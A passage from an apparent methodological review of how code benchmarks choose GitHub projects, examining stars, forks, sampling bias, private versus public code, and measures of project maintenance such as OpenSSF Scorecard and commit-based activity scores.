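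A fork of a template may mean something different from a fork of an ordinary project, because GitHub has a separate button for copying templates. Many templates also contain little code of their own, and some of the suspicious patterns that SonarQube reports will be harmless. We therefore can't conclude from the study that heavily forked JavaScript projects are less secure in general. But its results make it hard to defend using forks as a measure of quality in every language, as a benchmark does when it sets the same minimum number of forks for all its projects.

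### Popular benchmarks and working code

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* compared influence with code quality in a narrower field, the repositories that accompany safety benchmarks for language models. Its researchers found 31 benchmarks, 27 of which had public repositories. They measured influence by citations and stars, and quality by four automatic measures, including the score from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style. They also recorded how actively the benchmarks' authors maintained their repositories. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant correlation between either citations or stars and any measure of quality or maintenance.

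A repository's stars did correlate with its authors' fame, measured by the citation count of its most-cited author (correlation 0.58). The researchers also spent up to four hours trying to get each repository working, and only 39% of the benchmarks had code that ran without changes. Papers with runnable code collected citations faster than papers with no accessible code (p = 0.004). The test didn't establish a difference between papers whose code ran and papers whose code failed to run, so the faster citations may be partly due to publishing code at all.

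With 27 repositories, a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be significant at the usual 0.05 level, even before any correction, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship between stars and quality. These are also research repositories, often written to support a single paper, and they differ a lot from the long-lived projects that supply tasks for code benchmarks. The finding is more relevant to people choosing a benchmark, who shouldn't assume a famous one is well built.

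### Stars as a coarse filter

Stars look more useful for the easier job of telling serious software from everything else on GitHub. Munaiah, Kroh and colleagues tested them on this in *Curating GitHub for Engineered Software Projects* (2016). They define an *engineered project* as one that follows sound engineering practice in areas such as documentation, testing and project management. The definition excludes homework, collections of text files and computer backups.

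They built a tool, reaper, that looks for eight signs of such practice:

- files that are connected to each other
- more than one main contributor
- automated building and testing
- comments in the code
- a steady history of commits
- use of GitHub's issues
- a licence
- unit tests

They then trained classifiers, programs that learn from examples, to sort repositories by these signs. The engineered projects in one set of examples came from organisations such as Amazon and Mozilla, while those in the other seemed useful to people besides their developers.

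To compare the classifiers with stars, two of the researchers independently reviewed repositories by hand until they had 100 that both judged to be engineered and 100 that both judged not to be. A rule's *precision* is the share of the repositories it accepts that are engineered, and its *recall* is the share of the engineered repositories that it accepts.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
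| At least 1,123 stars | None accepted | 0% |
| At least 500 stars | None accepted | 0% |
| At least 50 stars | 100% | 11% |
| At least 10 stars | 96% | 27% |
| Best classifier | 82% | 83% |

A minimum of ten stars accepted 27 of the engineered projects and only one of the others, for a precision of 96% (27/28). This is the best evidence in favour of stars, because it shows that even a very low threshold keeps out nearly all the projects that aren't engineered. The best classifier found three times as many engineered projects but also accepted 18 of the 100 others. One of these was a set of static web pages for a conference, which the star rule rejected only because few people had starred it. The star rule wrongly rejected jruby-ldap, a well-tested library from the team that maintains a version of the Ruby language, because it had only seven stars.

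The precision would be lower on GitHub itself, where far fewer than half of the repositories are engineered. If *π* is the share that are, the precision of the ten-star rule is

0.27*π* / (0.27*π* + 0.01(1 − *π*)).

Munaiah and colleagues applied the best classifier to nearly two million repositories, and it accepted about 20% of them. If 20% is the true share of suitable repositories, precision falls from 96% to 87%. But the classifier wrongly accepts 18% of unsuitable repositories, so it will overestimate the share, perhaps by a lot. If the true share is 5%, precision falls to 59%. The 0.01 in the formula also comes from a single misclassified repository, so these estimates are all rough.

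None of the 200 repositories had 500 or more stars, so the test can't show how precise the thresholds used by Code2Bench, Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-bench-Live are. Their precision is probably high too, but it can't be perfect, because some of the most-starred repositories are not software, as Borges and Valente found. Low recall is less of a problem for a benchmark that needs only 20 projects, as long as the projects it leaves out resemble those it keeps. But it means a project with few stars may well be properly engineered. In this test, 73 of the 100 engineered projects had fewer than ten stars.

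Munaiah and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Roehm and colleagues, because stars can help separate software projects from homework and still be useless for ranking the projects that remain. "Engineered" also doesn't mean that the code is good. For example, the tool checks how much test code a project has, but not whether the tests would catch a mistake. Roehm and colleagues removed test code before they measured anything, so their study doesn't cover test quality either. Benchmark makers don't need a proxy for it. Most benchmarks built from GitHub issues have to run each project's tests anyway, and could record how much of the code they exercise.

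### Training on popular code

Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models learn more from popular projects, as they might if those projects had better code. As part of *SantaCoder*, a project to build a small language model for Java, JavaScript and Python, they trained a model only on files from repositories with at least five stars. It did significantly worse at writing code from descriptions than a model trained without that filter.

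The experiment shows that even a threshold of five stars can remove code that is useful for training, and benchmark makers often set thresholds a hundred times higher. This doesn't mean that starred code is worse, because the filter also removes a large amount of code, and a model may learn more from a varied collection of mediocre programs than from a smaller, tidier one. A benchmark also has a different purpose from a training set and needs far fewer projects.

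## Do popular projects represent ordinary software?

Popular projects could have average code and still be unusual in other ways, such as their size, age or number of contributors. To check this, Maj and colleagues compared the most-starred projects on GitHub with random samples of one million Java projects and 200,000 Python projects. They also collected JavaScript projects but left them out because many of the dates looked wrong.

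They calculated five intrinsic attributes for each project:

- **Age:** the number of days between the first commit and the latest one.
- **Size:** the number of lines of code.
- **Developers:** the number of different names in the commit history. This can be too high, because some people use more than one name.
- **Versions:** the number of times a commit created, changed or deleted a file.
- **C-index:** the experience of the project's most experienced developer. Someone who has made at least three commits to each of three projects has a C-index of 3, and so on.

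The table gives the medians for all projects and for the 1,000 most-starred projects in each language. For three attributes, the paper shows the most-starred projects' values only in charts, where they are higher than those for all projects in both languages.

| Attribute | Java, all | Java, most starred | Python, all | Python, most starred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in days | 7 | 2,581 | 46 | 1,440 |
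| C-index | 2 | 19 | 2 | 15.5 |
| Developers | 2 | Higher | 2 | Higher |
| Lines of code | 655 | Higher | 448 | Higher |
| Versions | 16 | Higher | 16 | Higher |

Half of all Java projects were finished or abandoned within a week, whereas the median for the most-starred ones is about seven years. About 17% of the addresses on the researchers' list didn't work, and the list may be missing projects created between 2015 and 2019, but neither problem could plausibly explain such a large gap.

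Any serious project would look unusual beside a population like this, so Maj and colleagues also tried a fairer comparison. They removed projects with fewer than 100 lines of code, less than seven days of history or fewer than ten commits, which eliminated 71% of the Java projects and 55% of the Python ones. (The paper joins these conditions with "and", but it must mean "or", because fewer than half of the Java projects have under 100 lines.) The starred projects were still larger, older and busier than the remaining ones. A stricter filter would presumably narrow the gap, but the researchers left open what counts as a properly developed project.

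Requiring a minimum number of stars removes far more projects than requiring a minimum age. In the Java sample, a minimum of ten days would remove 52% of projects, while a minimum of ten stars would remove 98%. Star minimums affect even studies that sample at random. *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?* drew its 10,000 repositories using a search tool that covers only those with at least ten stars, which excluded most of GitHub before the study applied its own minimum of 100 stars.

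A newer and larger sample gives a similar picture of GitHub. In *Floating-Point Usage on GitHub*, Gilot, Wrigstad and Darulova (2025) studied how ordinary programs calculate with decimal numbers. They picked public repositories at random, excluded forks and collected basic facts about nearly 12 million. In half, no more than 36 minutes passed between the repository's creation and its last activity, and 19% were empty. The researchers kept the 11% that were at least 50 kilobytes, contained a recognised programming language and had been active for at least two months.

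Even in that group, only 20% of the repositories had any forks and only 31% had any issues. A benchmark that makes its tasks from GitHub issues therefore can't use the 69% without issues, whatever its rule about stars.

### The oddities in a star ranking

A star ranking also lets in projects that few researchers would want. Maj and colleagues took the 20 starred projects with the lowest score on each attribute in each language, 200 in all, and sorted them by hand:

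| Kind of project | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny parts for user interfaces, with little activity | 43% | 0% |
| Valid but extremely small projects | 16% | 32% |
| Tutorials and example programs | 17% | 9% |
| Documents, such as interview questions and knitting patterns | 4% | 15% |
| Research code developed elsewhere and deposited on GitHub | 0% | 21% |
| Occasional copies of a repository kept elsewhere | 9% | 5% |
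| Discontinued projects with no code on the main branch | 1% | 5% |

The columns add up to 90% and 87%, and the paper doesn't explain the rest. It concludes that none of these projects is useful, which is too harsh if it means useful to anyone, since a small user-interface component can be in thousands of apps. But such a component offers very little to a study of how software develops over time.

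These 200 projects are the extremes, so the percentages don't describe popular projects in general. If the 200 came from the 1,000 most-starred projects in each language, they make up at most a tenth of those projects. Many of the 200 would also fail benchmarks' other conditions, such as working tests or a long list of merged pull requests.

### Do research findings change with the sample?

A sample can differ from its population without doing any harm. If the cleanliness of a kitchen has nothing to do with the restaurant's age, inspectors who visit only old restaurants will still get the right answer. Maj and colleagues therefore reran several published studies, replacing the starred projects with randomly chosen ones. The results were mixed:

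| Subject | Original finding from starred projects | Result with random projects |
|---|---|---|
| Method chaining in Java | Long chains became more common | No increase |
| A tool that corrects formatting | About 94% of its corrections are right, and it does better on large projects | Similar or slightly lower accuracy, and no clear link with size |
| Code smells in Python | Machine-learning projects differ from others if they are small or large | Almost no differences |
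| Type annotations in Python | Use is growing, but most code has none | Same conclusion, with different amounts |

A method chain is a series of operations joined by dots, such as `name.trim().toLowerCase()`. Nakamaru and colleagues found that 42% of popular Java projects in 2010 contained a chain of more than seven operations, and 50% did in 2018. They took this as a sign that programmers increasingly accept the style. When Maj and colleagues repeated the comparison with starred projects, the share with chains of eight rose by 13 percentage points. In three random samples, it changed by −2, +0.6 and +0.7 percentage points.

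Each sample had 250 projects per year. If about half of the projects contain a long chain, the margin of error for one sample is about nine points, so no single random sample rules out the original rise of eight points. Pooling the three samples gives an average change of −0.2 points with a margin of about five, which makes a rise of eight unlikely.

But these random samples included every kind of Java project, however small, and a short exercise is unlikely to contain a chain of eight. Experienced programmers on large projects may well have changed their habits, and Maj and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower population might support the original finding. Their result undermines the original claim as it was presented, which was about Java programmers in general.

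The formatting tool learns a project's style from its existing code and suggests corrections. Its makers had tested it on 19 popular JavaScript projects. Maj and colleagues drew ten random samples from JavaScript projects with at least 5,000 lines, a year of history and two developers. The tool was significantly less accurate than in the original test in three samples and statistically no different in the other seven, with accuracy between 90% and 95%. Users would hardly notice the change, but the tool no longer did clearly better when it had more code to learn from, which matters to anyone deciding whether to use it on a small project. The rerun used the tool's default settings because the original settings were missing, so the choice of projects may not explain every difference.

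Code smells are patterns in code that often accompany errors or make a program hard to maintain. Jebnoun and colleagues compared 59 machine-learning projects with 59 popular Python projects. The two groups differed in the number of smells among small and large projects, but not among medium-sized ones. When Maj and colleagues reran the comparison with random projects, the difference disappeared for large projects in every sample and for small ones in all but one. The difference for large projects also disappeared with a fresh set of popular projects, so stars don't explain the whole result. Only six of the machine-learning projects were small, too few for a firm conclusion about small projects either way.

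The study of type annotations (type hints) held up best. Di Grazia and Pradel examined 9,655 popular Python projects and concluded that developers were gradually adding annotations but that most code still had none. Maj and colleagues, with help from Di Grazia and Pradel, repeated the analysis on random projects that had lasted at least a week and had more than 100 lines of Python, and they reached the same conclusion.

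The amounts were quite different. The popular projects contained nearly 800,000 annotations in 2021, spread over 668 projects, or about 1,200 each. The random projects contained fewer than 250,000 over 1,040 projects, or less than 240 each. Developers changed an annotation in 5.5% of commits to the popular projects and 2.1% of commits to the random ones. So the popular sample was good enough to show that annotations were rare, but it would have misled anyone who wanted to know how many a typical project has. (The random sample also left out projects that started before 2015, which may explain part of the difference.)

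These few cases can't show how often samples of popular projects give wrong answers. Maj and colleagues could rerun only studies whose software still worked and whose list of projects they could replace.

### Measuring the effect of popularity

Researchers can also measure how much a result depends on popularity by sampling separately at each level of stars. Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás (2026), in *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, did this for 116,211 GitHub repositories that had received pull requests from AI agents. They looked for files that help a team guide and check such agents, such as written instructions for the agent or a template for pull requests. They tried to examine every repository with more than 100 stars and 1,000 random ones from each of three lower bands:

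| Stars | Share of all repositories | Share with at least one such file |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 2.4% | 65.3% |
| 10 to 100 | 3.2% | 46.4% |
| 1 to 9 | 13.7% | 33.7% |
| None | 80.7% | 17.4% |

To get a figure for the whole population, they weighted each band by its share of all repositories:

0.024 × 65.3% + 0.032 × 46.4% + 0.137 × 33.7% + 0.807 × 17.4% ≈ 21.7%.

A study limited to repositories with more than 100 stars would have reported a figure three times as high. The true gap may be even larger, because about 14% of the chosen repositories without stars were no longer available, compared with 3% of the most popular ones. The missing repositories were probably less well organised than those still available.

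The table also suggests that setting a minimum number of stars distorts the sample less than taking the top-ranked repositories, since those with 10 to 100 stars fall between the extremes. But the share rises from each star range to the next, so even a low minimum changes the result.

### How a filter can reverse a relationship

Filtering can make a number too high or too low, and it can also turn a positive relationship into a negative one. Malviya-Thakur and Mockus showed this with over 100,000 repositories in *The Role of Data Filtering in Open Source Software Ranking and Selection*. They used regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding the rest constant. Their model predicted a project's stars from its commits, age, number of authors and number of core developers, all on logarithmic scales.

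In the full sample, the coefficient for commits was +0.023, so a project with twice as many commits as another, but otherwise the same, would have about 1.6% more stars (2^0.023 ≈ 1.016). When the researchers reran the model on only the projects with at least ten authors, the coefficient became −0.52, so twice as many commits went with about 30% fewer stars (2^−0.52 ≈ 0.70).

To see how this can happen, suppose there are 1,000 projects, 990 with small teams and ten with large teams. In each group, half the projects have few commits and half have many.

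| Team | Projects | Average stars, few commits | Average stars, many commits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten authors | 990 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Ten or more authors | 10 | 300 | 240 | −60 |
| All | 1,000 | 4.98 | 5.37 | +0.39 |

More commits go with more stars overall because small teams run 99% of the projects. A researcher who studies only the ten large teams will find the opposite and may conclude that frequent commits put people off, which is correct for those ten but wrong for the other 990. The difference may arise because many commits in a small project show that somebody finished the work, while the large teams with the most commits are companies building specialised software that few outsiders need.

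The real reversal is smaller than the change of sign suggests, because the coefficient in the full sample was close to zero. It is unlikely to be due to chance, since −0.52 is more than four times its standard error in size. The model already controlled for the number of authors, so the filter would have made little difference if the same relationship held for projects of every size. Commits and stars are probably related differently in large teams. If so, each result is correct for its own population, and it would be a mistake to apply either one to the other population.

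Malviya-Thakur and Mockus filtered projects by number of authors because they wanted to predict stars, but filtering by popularity also favours large teams. Some benchmarks, such as CRBugBench, filter by both.

### Should a benchmark resemble GitHub?

According to It's FOSS, GitHub had 630 million repositories in 2025, including over 121 million created that year. Few benchmark makers would want the same mix of projects, because it would consist largely of exercises, experiments and empty folders. Even Malviya-Thakur and Mockus, who argue against filtering by popularity, say that a plain random sample of 1,000 repositories would yield tiny, inactive projects that aren't worth studying in detail.

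Counting projects is also a poor way to measure their importance. SQLite is one project among hundreds of millions, but a mistake in it can affect every program that includes it. On this view, a benchmark should give widely used libraries far more weight than their number suggests, and stars are a rough way to find them.

This is a good argument against using all of GitHub as the population, but it doesn't show that popular projects are the right one. It could support at least three other populations.

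A benchmark may be meant to represent all seriously developed software. Its maker can then exclude exercises by size, age or activity and sample from the remaining projects. Maj and colleagues' comparison suggests that the most-starred projects would be a poor substitute for that sample, because they differed from the rest even after the filter had removed the smallest and shortest-lived projects.

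"Ordinary software" can also mean software in proportion to its use. Koch and colleagues' comparison of stars with downloads showed that stars are a weak guide to this as well. Researchers' judgment of what is important can be just as unreliable. Those who test tools for checking decimal arithmetic often use functions from the GNU Scientific Library, a well-known collection of mathematical routines. Gilot and colleagues found that only 0.084% of C files with decimal arithmetic used the GNU library's common mathematical functions, whereas 17% included C's standard mathematics library.

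The third way to define ordinary software is to weight it by how much work people do on it. This seems closest to what a company wants to know when it chooses a coding assistant. A bank may depend on OpenSSL for every transaction, but its programmers work on the bank's own systems, so the assistant would too. By this measure, popular libraries deserve much less weight than they would get by number of users, and private code deserves far more.

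The right choice depends on the benchmark's purpose. Weighting by use is reasonable for BinMetric, because developers build libraries such as OpenSSL and zstd into many other products, and analysts will come across their functions in compiled programs. Weighting by work is more suitable for a test of everyday programming help. Benchmark makers should say which they chose, and naming the population is the first step in the procedure that Maj and colleagues recommend.

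Benchmark builders should also check the tasks, since good projects can still yield untypical code. Gilot and colleagues did this for FPBench, a set of 131 functions for testing tools that analyse floating-point arithmetic. Its functions have about as many inputs as ordinary ones but are much simpler in structure. Only 1.5% combine a loop, a condition and a call to another function, compared with 26% of the C functions from GitHub that use floating-point arithmetic. The researchers suspect that people chose programs their own tools could already handle. FPBench's functions weren't selected by GitHub stars, so avoiding popularity as a criterion doesn't guarantee a representative benchmark.

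### What public repositories leave out

Everything so far concerns public code on GitHub, which is only part of the world's software. Some open-source projects are on other sites or on their developers' own servers. *The penumbra of open source* (2021) found that projects outside the central platforms are maintained for longer and are more academic and more collaborative. *Modeling Sampling Workflows for Code Repositories* (2026) questions whether GitHub represents open-source software, and suggests starting from Software Heritage, an archive that covers GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and other sites.

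The lack of company code is a much bigger gap. Most contributions on GitHub go to private repositories, and many companies keep their code elsewhere. *CIDR* (2026), which presents a dataset of industrial source code, argues that open-source collections contain too much Python, JavaScript and PHP, and too little software with thousands of connected modules, decades of history and detailed business rules. This is plausible, but the paper argues it rather than measuring it, and people who offer industrial code as an alternative have an interest in making that argument.

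Direct comparisons are rare, because companies seldom let researchers see their code. In one of the best, *Studying LLM Performance on Closed- and Open-source Data* (2024), Ahmed, Bird and colleagues had access to some of Microsoft's largest codebases. They compared functions from developer tools, online services, desktop programs and internal systems with functions from the 10,000 most-starred public projects in each of two languages, C# and C++, and the result depended on the language.

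For C#, the two kinds of code looked much the same. For C++, the functions were similar in length, but a language model's tokenizer split Microsoft's variable and function names into more pieces, which suggests longer or less familiar names. The models tested also did clearly worse on Microsoft's C++, while the differences for C# were mostly small.

Another part of the study gives a better idea of how different the C++ was. For each Microsoft function, the researchers searched a mixed pool of public and Microsoft code for the most similar functions:

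| Language | Microsoft's share of the pool | Microsoft's share of the matches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 15.7% | 20.85% | 1.3 |
| C++ | 4.5% | 32.75% | 7.3 |

If Microsoft's code had been no different from public code, the ratios would have been close to 1. The C# ratio was fairly close, but in C++ the search picked Microsoft functions more than seven times as often as expected from their share of the pool. Ahmed and colleagues don't know why, but suggest company habits, the practices of particular projects or the age of the code as possible explanations. They had to leave out functions of more than 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the similarity in length applies only to fairly short functions. And because the public code came from highly starred projects, they can't separate the effect of being private from that of being less popular.

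Open-source and company projects can also differ in how they are developed, even when their code looks alike. Rahman, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing The Influence of Continuous Integration*, compared 150 open-source projects that GitHub had picked as good examples with 123 projects from one company. With continuous integration, a tool builds the software and runs its tests whenever somebody submits a change. After the open-source projects adopted it, the typical monthly share of bugs that developers closed rose from 3% to 15%. In the company's projects, it went from 4% to 3%, a change that could be due to chance. Developers also began to commit more often in the open-source projects but not in the company's.

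Rahman and colleagues think the company's programmers gained little because they submitted changes too rarely to get quick feedback. The teams also differed in size, averaging 53 programmers per open-source project and 17 per company project. Whatever the cause, a manager who relied on the open-source result would have expected an improvement that didn't come. *How Different is Test Case Prioritization for Open and Closed Source Projects?* (2020) similarly reports that the best order for running tests in a closed-source project differed from the best order in open-source ones.

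Each of these comparisons involves a single company or project, so they can't show what company code is like in general. The division between open and closed software is also unclear. *The Capability of Code Review as a Communication Network* (2025) points out that "open source" refers to a licence, not a way of working. Its examples include React, Android and Visual Studio Code, which are public but led by Meta, Google and Microsoft. A benchmark that includes such projects may come closer to company practice than one built from volunteers' projects, at least for large technology companies. It would still contain little of the software that hospitals or insurers write for themselves.

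Maj and colleagues give commercial software as an example of a population that is easy to describe but usually impossible to sample, because most of it isn't public. Benchmark makers can buy some private code, as Deng and colleagues did, but the start-ups that sold their code may have little in common with a bank that would never sell its own.

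## How can a project's credibility and maintenance be judged?

Credibility and maintenance are the last two of BinMetric's five criteria, and they depend more on the people who run a project than on its code. Shang and colleagues measure maintenance by average releases and commits, but they don't quantify credibility. Other researchers have tried to measure both more directly.

### What a good name is meant to guarantee

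People trust a project from a reputable organisation because they assume that someone reviews each change and that the organisation knows where the code came from and will keep fixing faults. A company choosing a library needs all of this, but benchmark makers need less because they copy the code as it stood on a certain date, and their tasks stay the same even if the maintainers quit a year later.

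Reputation is hard to score because a security engineer and a game developer would name different organisations as reputable. A famous company may also keep demos and abandoned experiments under the same GitHub account as its main products. Well-known maintainers attract more stars, so benchmark makers who have already selected by stars learn little more by checking whether the maintainer is well known.

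*Is this GitHub Project Maintained?* (Coelho, Valente and colleagues, 2020) compared 754 active projects with 248 that their developers had archived or declared unmaintained. Organisations owned 74% of the active projects but 37% of the unmaintained ones. In a larger group of 2,856 projects that looked unmaintained, 60% of those owned by organisations had survived for four years, compared with 53% of those owned by individuals. Because this larger group contains only projects that had apparently stopped, it can't show whether organisations abandon fewer projects.

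Membership of a foundation is easier to check than reputation. The Apache Software Foundation, for example, publishes a list of its projects and sets rules for how they make decisions and releases. There is little evidence that such rules lead to fewer faults. In Amit and Feitelson's data, bug fixes made up 26% of commits in Apache's less popular projects, compared with 20% in the median GitHub project. The difference could mean either more bugs or more thorough fixing.

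### Scoring what maintainers do

Another approach is to ignore who runs a project and check how they run it. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group sponsored by the Linux Foundation, launched a tool for this in 2020. As *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022) explains, the tool runs 18 checks on a repository, scores each from 0 to 10 and calculates a weighted average:

total = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …),

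where *s*₁ is the score on the first check and *w*₁ is its weight. The weight is 10 for a critical risk, 7.5 for a high one, 5 for a medium one and 2.5 for a low one. Suppose a project gets 0 for code review (weight 7.5), 10 for maintenance (7.5) and 10 for having a licence (2.5). On these three checks alone, its total would be (0 + 75 + 25) / 17.5, or about 5.7.

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, collected Scorecard results for 146,951 packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry. Five of the checks bear on credibility or maintenance:

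| Check | What it asks | Weight | Result for the npm packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Review | Does someone review changes before they go in? | 7.5 | 74.6% score zero |
| Branch-Protection | Do GitHub's settings protect the main code from unapproved changes? | 7.5 | 85.9% score zero |
| Maintained | Is the project at least 90 days old and active? | 7.5 | 86.7% score zero |
| Signed-Releases | Do developers sign releases, so that users can verify their origin? | 7.5 | No result for 97.7% |
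| Contributors | Do contributors come from at least two organisations? | 2.5 | Left out because it takes too much computing |

Most of these packages fail the checks on review and activity, and the check closest to provenance hardly ever gives a result.

Evidence that a high total goes with fewer faults is mixed. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, studied 2,422 JavaScript and Python packages and found that, contrary to their expectations, each extra point in a package's total went with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities (security faults). The total explained 4% of the variation, and models using the separate checks explained at most 12%. Every package in the sample had at least one reported vulnerability, so the study couldn't show whether well-run projects are more likely to have none. The packages also averaged 72 million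 downloads over 12 months, and heavily used software attracts more people looking for security holes.

The larger npm study matched packages on size, age, downloads and other characteristics. Packages with an above-average total score had about 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities than similar packages with a lower score, compared with an average of 16.4 across all packages. But packages that did well on the code review check had more open vulnerabilities. The matching may not have removed every difference between large and small teams.

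The favourable result is probably partly circular, because one of the 18 checks counts open vulnerabilities, and a package with many of them gets a lower total. The count also includes vulnerabilities in the libraries a package uses, so it partly measures how promptly the developers update those libraries. Someone choosing C functions for a decompilation test would learn little from it. Neither study counted ordinary bugs.

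Both reputation and some of these checks work against small projects. A person working alone cannot have contributors from two organisations and has no colleague to review changes, although the 2022 study treats the code-review check as not applicable to such projects. Yet the JavaScript package imurmurhash, which turns text into short numerical codes, has a single maintainer and, according to *Towards Sustainable and Secure Reuse in Dependency Supply Chains* (2025), 23.6 million users. A small team is a risk for anyone who needs support for years, since the project may be abandoned when one person leaves. But it doesn't show that the code is poor, and a benchmark maker who can read the code doesn't need to guess its quality from the size of the team.

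### What release and commit totals measure

Lifetime totals of commits and releases show roughly how much work has gone into a project, but not when that work happened. Li, Nourry and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own commit counts in *Cross-Ecosystem Packages As Multilingual* (2026).

A measure of present activity has to compare periods. Panter and Eisty (2026), in *MALTA*, a method for finding abandoned software, compare the latest 18 months with the 24 months before them:

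activity = min(1, *r*₂ / *r*₁) × *e*^(−*t*/180),

where *r*₁ is the number of commits per month in the earlier period, *r*₂ is the number per month in the later one, and *t* is the number of days since the last commit. They leave out merges and changes that affect only documentation. Here are two invented projects:

| | Old project | Young project |
|---|---|---|
| Commits, lifetime | 12,000 | 1,770 |
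| Releases, lifetime | 90 | 14 |
| Commits in the earlier 24 months | 240 (10 a month) | 960 (40 a month) |
| Commits in the latest 18 months | 18 (1 a month) | 810 (45 a month) |
| Days since last commit | 360 | 3 |
| Activity | 0.1 × *e*^(−2) ≈ 0.01 | 1 × *e*^(−3/180) ≈ 0.98 |

The old project has almost seven times as many commits and six times as many releases, although nobody has worked on it for nearly a year. If a benchmark included both, its projects would average 6,885 commits and 52 releases, which would look healthy.

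The formula compares each project with its own past, so a project that slows from 100 commits a month to 50 loses half its score, even though it is still more active than most projects.

### Why the counts can mislead

Some projects, including SQLite and FFmpeg in BinMetric, use GitHub only to host a copy of their code. SQLite's developers work in Fossil, their own version-control system, and FFmpeg keeps its main repository on its own server. Their commits appear on GitHub, but much of the discussion and review happens elsewhere, so anyone who judged them by GitHub issues and pull requests could conclude that the maintainers ignore their users.

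Researchers can find many such copies automatically. Git, the system behind GitHub, gives each commit a code called a hash, which it calculates from the contents and history up to that point. If the same hash appears on two sites, one repository is almost certainly a copy of the other or shares some of its history. *The penumbra of open source* used this to remove duplicates from its sample of projects outside GitHub. The method would miss SQLite's copy, because converting the history from Fossil to Git produces new hashes, so a benchmark maker would have to read the project's introductory page to identify it.

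Counts of GitHub releases miss versions that developers publish elsewhere. Zahan and Williams dropped two Scorecard checks partly because npm developers mostly publish through the registry instead of GitHub. A package can have dozens of published versions and no GitHub releases. Counting registry versions would fix this for JavaScript, but C has no single equivalent registry. Release counts also depend on policy, since one team may publish every week and another once a year, even if both do the same amount of work over that year.

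Commit counts also depend on how a team merges pull requests. Some teams keep every commit, while others combine each pull request's commits into one. For 200 pull requests of six commits each, the first method leaves 1,200 commits in the history and the second leaves 200.

Commit counts also include commits by bots, programs that make routine changes automatically. *Detecting and Characterizing Bots that Commit Code* (2020) estimated that about 1% of open-source commit authors were bots. The nine bots found in a random sample had each made between 10 and 1,500 times as many commits as the other authors. One common bot, Dependabot, proposes updates to the libraries that a project uses. If a project accepts these updates automatically, its commit count can keep rising after all its developers have left.

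AI coding agents have since overtaken Dependabot in number of commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories. In data up to autumn 2025, it found 1,127,201 commits by GitHub Copilot's agent, which first appeared in November 2024, and 475,379 by Dependabot over more than eight years. In its data for April 2026, the agents that can be identified from commits were making over 320,000 commits a month.

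Other researchers counted projects instead of commits. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of agents by mid-October 2025, and that in some repositories an agent had co-authored most of the commits. *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports a share of 22% to 29% among 128,018 projects by 21 February 2026.

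Filtering out these commits is difficult because many agents commit under the developer's name. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits with signs of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, but only 28,154 came from its own account. A filter that removes known bot accounts would miss nearly 97% of the Claude Code commits they found.

It isn't clear that benchmark makers should remove agent-written commits. A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug and checks the result has maintained the project. But a commit now takes less human effort than it used to, so *G-Issue*'s minimum of 5,000 commits represents less human effort for a project from 2026 than for one from 2016.

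### Response times and classifiers

How maintainers respond to other people is harder to inflate by accident. The ten well-known Java projects in *G-Issue* all met the 5,000-commit threshold, but their average time to close an issue ranged from 37 to 1,220 days. The slowest, Spring Framework, had 22,208 commits, and the fastest, SkyWalking, had 6,242. A few extreme cases can raise these averages a lot, such as one Spring issue that stayed open for 15 years. The figures also cover only closed issues, so a project that never closes its hardest ones looks faster than it is.

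Panter and Eisty combine recent activity (weighted 0.55) with the handling of pull requests (0.35) and GitHub data (0.10). The GitHub data include stars, forks and whether the project is archived (made read-only by its owner). They give stars and forks little weight because they think such data mostly show attention.

The method was tested on 11,047 packages from Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. The combined score had an AUC of 0.783, meaning an actively maintained package scored higher than a declining one in about 78% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

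Coelho and colleagues trained a classifier on the 1,002 projects described earlier to identify unmaintained projects. It used 13 counts, including commits, issues and new contributors, for each three-month period over two years. The most useful was the number of commits in the latest three months, so a benchmark maker with little time could check that first. When tested on projects held back from training, 86% of those it classified as unmaintained were unmaintained (precision), and it found 81% of all the unmaintained ones (recall).

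They then applied the classifier to 5,783 other popular projects, and it labeled 2,856 of them, almost half, as unmaintained. They could check 129 of these labels, using developers' replies and notices in the projects' documentation, and counted 103 as correct, a precision of 80%. The classifier also identified 108 of 112 projects that were openly declared unmaintained, though these were presumably the easy cases.

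It was also quick. Of the 103 confirmed projects, 77 had commits from the past year, so a rule that requires a full year without commits would have missed them.

### Is a finished project unmaintained?

The 80% precision counts finished projects as unmaintained, which is debatable. In 54 of the 103 cases counted as correct, the developers had described their project as finished, meaning they planned no new features but would fix important bugs. If such projects count as maintained, only 49 of the 129 verdicts were right, and precision falls to 38%. Coelho and colleagues acknowledge that finished projects may be less risky to use than deprecated ones.

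A project without recent updates may be finished. The package imurmurhash implements a fixed algorithm and uses no other packages, and nobody had updated it for 11 years. When a user suggested that people stop using it, the maintainer replied that there was "nothing to update". *Analyzing Maintenance Activities of Software Libraries* (2023) therefore proposes separate labels for finished projects and for dormant ones, whose developers have paused work. *PVAC* (2024) gives a similar example, the password-recovery tool bruteforce-luks, which stayed at the same version from one Debian release to the next and is probably complete.

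Formulas based on activity can't make this distinction. If a finished package receives no pull requests, Panter and Eisty drop that part of the score and rescale the rest. With no recent commits, the highest score it can get is

0.10 / (0.55 + 0.10) ≈ 0.15,

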